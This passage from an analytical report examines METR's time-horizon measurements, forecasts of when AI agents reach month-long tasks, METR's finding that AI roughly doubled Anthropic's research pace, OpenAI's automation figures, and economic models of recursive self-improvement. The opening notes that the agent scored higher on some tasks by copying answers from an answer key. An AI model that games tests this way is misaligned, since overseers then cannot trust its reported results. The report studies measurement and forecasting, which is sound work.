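The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Even at one doubling every 89 days, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate more than a year of progress would. METR's usual rule makes sense for judging a digital worker, since an accountant can't use a reconciliation that an agent copied from an answer key. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead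 of its rivals.

As of mid-August, Mythos Preview was the newest model on METR's chart. METR's *Featured Research* lists a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but as of mid-November METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller research outputs, included no suite of longer tasks. Any horizon measured for a newer model on the existing tasks would be subject to the same limit.

METR has also proposed a measure with no fixed maximum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for the same money. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful gains. The $2,500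 estimate is very uncertain, and results from one contest cannot yet replace a series that goes back to 2019.

### How far away is a month of work?

METR counts a month of full-time work as 167 hours. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, so reaching a month would require a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings.

The 80% horizon is further from 167 hours. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, estimates that the companies' best internal models probably had 80% horizons of three to four hours. Going from three hours to 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings. The table counts from March 2026, and its middle row is close to the trend since 2023.

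| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) |

On METR's original trend, the 50% horizon would reach the target in 2030. Even the slowest row now gives an earlier date, because the models of 2025 and 2026 were above that trend. The starting point is also uncertain. With a doubling every four months, reaching the target would take 17 months from the low end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval (8.5 hours) and 6 months from the high end (55 hours). Starting the 80% calculation from the best public models' 1.5-hour horizon adds one doubling to every row.

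At the fastest rate, the best models would have passed a time horizon of 100 hours by the end of November 2026. METR's tasks are too short to show whether they have.

A 167-hour horizon would not mean that a model could take over the accountant's job for a month. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, and someone who already knew the company might need far less time. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others. Kwa asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no help. METR has no tasks that involve an extended exchange with a person, so its data cannot resolve this question.

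Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that gap still held, a 16-hour horizon in software would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes of screen work. Developers have worked hard on computer use since then, so the gap may well have narrowed.

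A longer time horizon does not proportionally reduce the need for human help. Kwa points out that an agent that needs help half as often may get stuck in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. The horizon is also shorter when the agent must be more reliable, which matters for work where a single error has serious consequences.

### Could the doublings themselves get shorter?

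The rows above assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR's doubling times fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting date moves later, which suggests that doublings may be getting shorter. If each doubling is quicker than the one before, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and can reach any length within a finite time.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

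*4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months*

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 16 hours | Months at a steady 4 per doubling | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 128 hours | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 512 hours (about three months of work) | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 16,384 hours (about eight years of work) | 40 | 26.1 |
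| 20 | Over 8,000 years of work | 80 | 35.1 |
| Unlimited | Any length | Never | 40 |

Acceleration would make little difference for a one-month task, since the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours after 12 months instead of 13.5. The gap would grow later, when a steady trend would still need years to reach projects that an accelerating trend would reach within months.

There is a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. People can complete projects of almost any length, and METR measures models against people. An AI system that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would therefore have no task length at which its success rate fell below half. Its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. The step from a one-year project to a two-year project may also require fewer new skills than the step from one hour to two.

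None of this shows that each doubling is already taking less time than the last. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date, on models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better. Models since then have improved faster, but a single rise in the growth rate would also produce shorter doubling times in later windows. In the invented example, the two curves are only about five weeks apart after three doublings, which is too close to tell them apart with confidence intervals as wide as those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

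Long-range predictions are also extremely sensitive to how quickly doublings are assumed to shorten. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, infinitely many take 80 months in total, compared with about 27 months if each takes 15% less. Kwa found the same problem in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing the number that sets this rate moves the model's predicted arrival of an AI system that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. It is reasonable to include shrinking doublings among the possible futures, but fitting such a curve to the present data to predict when it reaches infinity would imply far more precision than the data allow.

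### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, avoids relying on one set of tasks. No benchmark covers the whole history of language models, because old ones are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. The index links them through the models that took several. It uses a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability *θ* and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, so that the expected score is

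*1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 would score 12%, while models at 150, 160 and 170 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. Above that level the benchmark is saturated, and comparing models requires harder ones. The ability scale has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, but the points between them do not correspond to a number of hours or a share of jobs.

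To test whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI used the index, METR's time horizon, a second index built from mathematics benchmarks, and a benchmark called WeirdML. It fitted each of eight candidate curves to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later models' results, mainly over the following six months. It then added another observation and repeated the process. This method favours curves that predict new results over those that only match old ones.

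On the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines fit best overall, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The logarithm of METR's horizon rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate, so a steeper line means a shorter but still constant doubling time.

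In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index with a score of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. The best score rose by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 17 points a year, and by 11 points in the 10 months after that, or about 13 points a year. Two periods are too few to show that progress slowed, but there is no sign here that the improvement of public models was speeding up through June 2026.

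Progress may look faster when models that companies use internally are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. He argues that this interpretation is ruled out by the near-doubling of the pace that METR reports at Anthropic, which includes unreleased models.

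Revenue is a measure of progress that does not depend on test questions, although it reflects adoption as well as ability. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the growth rate of the total would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company grew any faster. Todd thinks the real test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total.

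### Was the speed-up a one-time gain?

One explanation for the faster trend is that developers began scaling up reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for correct answers, and that the gains from doing so will soon run out. Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could increase it many times over at almost no extra cost.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. It argues that reinforcement learning can grow a hundredfold while total compute roughly doubles, but that further growth is limited by how fast a company can increase its whole compute budget. At the old ratio of 100 units of pre-training compute to 1 of post-training, increasing post-training tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110 units, or 9%.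 Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, which is 82% more, and a third raises it to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much.

The timing and pattern of the speed-up support this view. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

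Epoch AI could not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because developers began to use more inference compute in the same few months. Inference compute has its own limit, since somebody has to pay for it on every task, but that limit need not arrive at the same time as the limit on reinforcement learning.

The predicted slowdown had not clearly appeared by late 2026. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview continued the steep rise in METR's time horizon, as far as METR could measure it, and the ECI was still climbing in June. This is weak evidence against a one-time gain, because the slowdown was predicted to appear by 2027 and the horizon data are least reliable in the period that matters. METR's work at Anthropic is stronger evidence against one. Zvi reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration since October 2025, and that it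 thinks most of the present speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

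## How much does AI already speed up its own development?

METR bases its view that AI explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up on an 11-week investigation inside the company. OpenAI published figures on its own research two weeks after METR's report. Researchers at both companies now hand much of their work to agents. However, only the Anthropic evidence points to a doubling in the pace of progress, and outsiders cannot check the most important parts of that evidence.

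### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to a list Zvi reproduces, its staff could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and measures of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They conducted about 15 interviews and met often with the two employees they believed knew most about measuring AI's effect on the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

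The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Its benchmarks have answers that software or a language model can mark. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic had given a lower factor of 1.7 in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae.

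METR also gave an overall judgement, which draws on the evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the index's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the risk that the benchmarks are a poor guide to useful ability.

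Most of the METR staff on the project came to hold this view, though some disagreement remained. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes their reasons to expect a smaller number: research usually gets harder as the easy gains run out, and AI progress depends heavily on growing compute. A large acceleration would therefore probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

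### How much of the doubling comes from AI?

Training compute kept growing and contributed to progress, but METR claims that its growth did not speed up enough to explain why scores rose faster. This matters because compute is the usual explanation for better models, and a burst of spending could have produced the same scores without any help from AI.

After ruling out compute as an explanation, METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It had no experiment to rely on, because nobody can observe how much progress Anthropic would have made that year without AI. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but METR found them hard to interpret.

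If AI supplied 80% of the speedup, as estimated, the uplift from AI alone is smaller than the doubling suggests. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9. AI then added 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so Anthropic would have moved at a pace of 1.18 without it. That makes the uplift from AI 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. Starting from METR's rounder factor of 2 gives about 1.7. The true uplift would be higher if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the old pace includes that help.

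This may explain some of the apparent disagreement between METR and Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. An uplift of 1.6 or 1.7 would fit that statement, even if the company's pace had doubled. But METR read a private version of the risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

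A fairly modest improvement in researchers' productivity could produce these numbers. Under the rough formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, an overall uplift of 1.7 with compute fixed would require researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive, since 2.6^0.55 ≈ 1.7. That is within the range of 2.1 to 2.8 that Kwa's examples gave for an eightfold increase in code. Because the formula is rough, this agreement suggests only that METR's estimate is plausible.

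Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't settle whether a faster pace can sustain itself.

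### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR warns that progress on messier work may have been slower than the index suggests. One reason to take this seriously is METR's March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model can improve on a test without improving equally at work that a colleague would accept.

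A second reason for caution is that the company's pace may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, in which case some of the doubling was a return to normal. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the pace measured in those years, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

The estimate could also be too low. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a year-long average would partly hide. Anthropic was continuing to automate more of its research, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The warning about well-specified tasks suggests instead that the estimate is too high, and METR did not claim to know which errors were larger.

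METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material. The evidence Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions and the headline change in the AECI, but they can't follow the reasoning from the internal records to the 80% attribution or tell whether another careful reader would have found a bottleneck. Full publication would probably not have ended the argument, because METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

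Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and so worsen the risks METR worries about. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

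McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's analysis will be most useful if it explains how the company separates the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025 and 2026.

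### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents complete individual research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The estimates are based on OpenAI's internal data, and no outside organisation graded the results.

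The rates differ greatly by kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table's rows mix broad categories (communication, analysis and infrastructure) with narrower tasks.

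| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences make the overall increase hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. For example, if agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, their overall success rate is 30% when monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks and coding the rest. If monitoring grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either job. A change in tasks could also hide real improvement, because people tend to give harder work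 to a tool they have come to trust. Repeating a fixed set of research tasks with each new model would separate changes in the agents' ability from changes in the tasks they are given.

Even the October figures are low compared with METR's time horizons. The best public models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, yet OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on real research tasks of two to four hours. These hours aren't equivalent, because METR times people who are new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher may finish something in three hours only because she already knows the code. But the gap fits METR's warning that results on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

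Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher using coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median was $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000. For each researcher, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

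This spending shows that researchers find agents useful, but it measures input to research rather than progress. An agent that works for eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full agent-workday to the total. A company that charges itself far less than the list price may also let its staff run agents on problems that no customer would pay to solve.

OpenAI's September report included some measures closer to output. The amount of code per contributor had risen several-fold since before 2025, and researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that the growth in experiments coincided with more available compute, so agents may not have caused it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that more lines of code do not necessarily mean more research progress. Agents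 also answered troubleshooting questions that researchers used to take to colleagues, and one team stopped holding its human-staffed support sessions.

OpenAI reported a much smaller change in the pace of improvement than METR found at Anthropic. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

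The comparison with Anthropic is inexact because Epoch AI's baseline covers many companies and starts when reasoning models had already raised the pace, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier record. The baselines could explain some of the difference. Anthropic may also have sped up more than OpenAI, either because it had been progressing slowly before or because it now gets more from AI. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's figures do not show that a large increase in the use of agents always doubles the pace of progress.

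### How much work Claude leads

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to track how much of its AI research Claude does. The share of the work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, and those ratings may contain systematic errors. If the errors were the same in both months, they would affect the trend less than the individual figures.

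The speed-up from this share of the work also depends on how much time it saves researchers. If the 26% represented about a quarter of their time and Claude reduced that time to zero, research could go at most 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, because the remaining 74% would still take as long as before. To approach a doubling, Claude must also save people time on the work they lead themselves. This is consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI mainly assists them.

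Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most internal research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of the year. This is possible, but the index covers only a few months, and the work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to hand over. Extending the trend in a straight line assumes that choosing a research direction is no harder to automate than running an experiment.

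Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure has a similar limitation, since Claude's share could rise without any increase in the total amount of code. If people kept writing as much as before, an 80% share would mean about five times as much code in total. But the share would also reach 80% if the total stayed the same and people wrote only a fifth as much, spending the rest of their time checking Claude's code. The eightfold rise in merged code that Kwa used is better evidence of a speed-up because it measures the total.

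### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic employees reported in Slack polls was about double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If everyone at Anthropic produced 12 times as much research with the same compute, progress would be almost four times as fast as without AI, according to Greenblatt's rough formula. That is more than METR's upper figure of 3, so either the employees overestimated their gains or much of the extra work did not advance the models.

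One problem is that people find it hard to imagine doing the same job without AI. An engineer might ask an agent for a chart that would have taken her two days by hand. The agent finishes in half an hour, so she could say she was 32 times as fast, but without the agent she might never have made the chart. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about the speed and the value of their work. The 349 survey respondents gave a median increase in value of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even these smaller numbers because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

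METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff in its review of the company's February risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that well-calibrated answers were hard to get.

People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

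That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful agents are in late 2026. Developers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would only reduce a twelvefold estimate to eightfold. The trial mainly shows that sincere, experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

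METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but in February 2026 it reported that the results were unreliable because some developers had refused to take part, and others had held back tasks, to avoid working without AI. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less.

When developers hold back tasks on which AI would help, a trial can miss much of the real gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she holds back three of the tasks on which AI helps, AI speeds up only two of the remaining seven, and the measured saving falls to 14%. Polls probably overstate the benefit while trials of this kind understate it, which is one reason METR gave more weight to measures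 of progress across the whole company.

### Does the contrary evidence still hold?

Only six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's later figure partly supersedes this one because it includes newer models, but the two are fairly close. A factor of 1.5 is at the bottom of METR's 95% interval, and METR's estimate could easily fall back towards it if the next few models gained less than the last few.

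Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's November figures are evidence against this, because they show that success rates roughly doubled or more between March and October. They do not fully refute it, because the mix of tasks may have changed. OpenAI's own index still gives some support to Naam's broader view that the company's progress has not taken off.

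In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and compared the agents' work with the human researchers'. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to measure a success rate, and newer models might do better.

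METR's findings are consistent with this result, because an AI system can double the pace of research without being able to produce a good paper alone. It can write code, run tests and find bugs while a person decides which question to pursue and whether to believe the answer. OpenAI found that its agents seldom did high-level planning, and its researchers complained that the agents lacked research judgement and produced poor work that needed close checking.

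This division of labour may be starting to change. Researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all of its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still attributed every main idea to people.

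OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 40% of the staff would cut the pace of research by about a quarter, so agents that made up for the loss would speed up research by a factor of about 1.3. The answer about compute implies a factor of about 1.2. These choices are hypothetical, and the staff may have been comparing the best agents with older ones instead of with no AI. Still, their answers imply a much smaller benefit than the Slack polls at Anthropic, perhaps because the question made people consider what they would lose.

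## Could AI research that feeds on itself compress years into months?

Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up AI research far more than the near-doubling METR reported at Anthropic. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI systems able to do a researcher's whole job could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That would be 5 orders of magnitude at his trend rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

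A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers and engineers, and he estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million. He expected this millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress by a smaller factor, because the automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. He thought a tenfold speed-up was a conservative guess.

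Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a similar case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They point out that better training methods, data and scaffolds could make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware, so progress would not have to wait for more chips. They argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, laboratories will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

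Automation could give AI research an initial speedup. The pace could then keep rising, or the gain could fade as the remaining problems get harder. The term "recursive self-improvement" obscures this difference. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) point out in METR's note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that AI does on its own.

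### When does growth feed on itself?

A standard model from the economics of innovation shows what decides the matter. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how far it reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. At *A* = 10, a developer needs a tenth of the compute it needed at the start. The model is

*growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)*

*L* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that fits the formula to the chosen units. The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how strongly extra effort raises the growth rate. If *λ* is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate, which can happen when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, then after a hundredfold improvement the same effort makes growth a tenth as fast.

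While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort and that doubling *A* also doubles *L*, because better software lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

*growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)*

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the exponent is positive and each improvement comes faster than the last. If *λ* is smaller, growth fades. If they are equal, software keeps improving at a steady exponential rate. A forecaster can therefore use the ratio *λ/β* to judge whether the feedback can sustain itself.

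The table shows how long software would take to improve after full automation. It starts with Aschenbrenner's tenfold jump, from 0.5 to 5 orders of magnitude a year, and uses invented exponents with *β* = 0.5.

| Improvement in software | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.8 | Effort stays at its new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 months | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 4.5 months |
| 1,000-fold | 5.2 months | 7.2 months | 10.4 months | 5.3 years |
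| 100,000-fold | 7.1 months | 12 months | 22.5 months | 55 years |

At the old pace, the 100,000-fold improvement would take ten years. With a ratio of 0.8, the burst fades but still delivers that improvement in less than two years. Aschenbrenner himself argued that the one-time increase in research effort could be large enough to produce a great deal of progress even if the chain reaction eventually died out. In the last column, better software adds nothing to research effort. The first tenfold gain still comes quickly, but the rest takes decades.

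Every column assumes the initial tenfold jump, so the table is no evidence that the jump would happen. *A* also has a physical limit. Aschenbrenner noted that another 25 orders of magnitude would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than about ten arithmetic operations, which is impossible. He saw no such obstacle to five orders of magnitude, because 2024 methods were still crude and the human brain learns from far less data.

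### What is the ratio?

Researchers can estimate the ratio from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty. In that case

*λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort*

with both rates in logarithms. Aschenbrenner reckoned that algorithms had improved 100-fold in four years while a leading laboratory's research effort had grown perhaps tenfold. A factor of 100 is two orders of magnitude and a factor of 10 is one, so the ratio is 2, comfortably enough for growth to feed on itself.

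In the full paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) arrive at 1, exactly on the boundary, by assuming that software improves threefold a year and research effort also triples.

The two estimates differ mainly in how they measure effort. Aschenbrenner counted people and adjusted roughly for their quality. Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips that researchers use for experiments, whose supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Their growth rate for people is higher too. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, whereas Aschenbrenner's tenfold growth in four years is about 1.8-fold a year.

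Other plausible inputs move the answer a long way in both directions.

| Software improvement per year | Growth in effort per year | Ratio | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 1.8× | 2.0 | Aschenbrenner |
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | Epoch AI author's guess for software |
| 3× | 2× | 1.6 | Low estimate of staff growth |
| 3× | 10× | 0.5 | Invented case with heavy use of AI agents |

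The last row is there because effort may now be growing much faster than it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress doesn't speed up to match, the ratio is lower than the older data suggest.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, which means that *β* is above zero. Eth and Davidson find the same for AI software. A fixed team's progress would therefore slow down, but this does not refute the case for an explosion, because the ratio concerns a workforce that grows as the software improves.

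### The work that AI does not speed up

The model so far has AI doing all of the research. In practice, AI speeds up some parts of a project and leaves others alone. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 55 of them 12 times as fast. Those 55 hours shrink to 4.6, the other 45 remain, and the project takes 49.6 hours. Overall it goes 2.0 times as fast. For a share *s* of the work and a speed-up of *f*,

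*overall factor = 1 / (1 − s + s/f)*

If AI speeds up 90 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold, those hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the whole project goes 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than tenfold. The twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls could therefore be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, if they applied to only about half of the work.

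The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, but researchers can change the mix, for instance by running more quick experiments and deliberating less over each one. Kwa's formula allows for this, so if coding was half the job, an eightfold gain in coding gives an uplift of 2.8, compared with 1.8 for a fixed mix. Kwa points out in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that a strict bottleneck outside coding would also limit the amount of code. If coding was half the job and researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their code output could at most double. A commenter on the post added that this assumes they wasted none of the code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much, so either the mix is flexible or a lot of the extra code contributes little.

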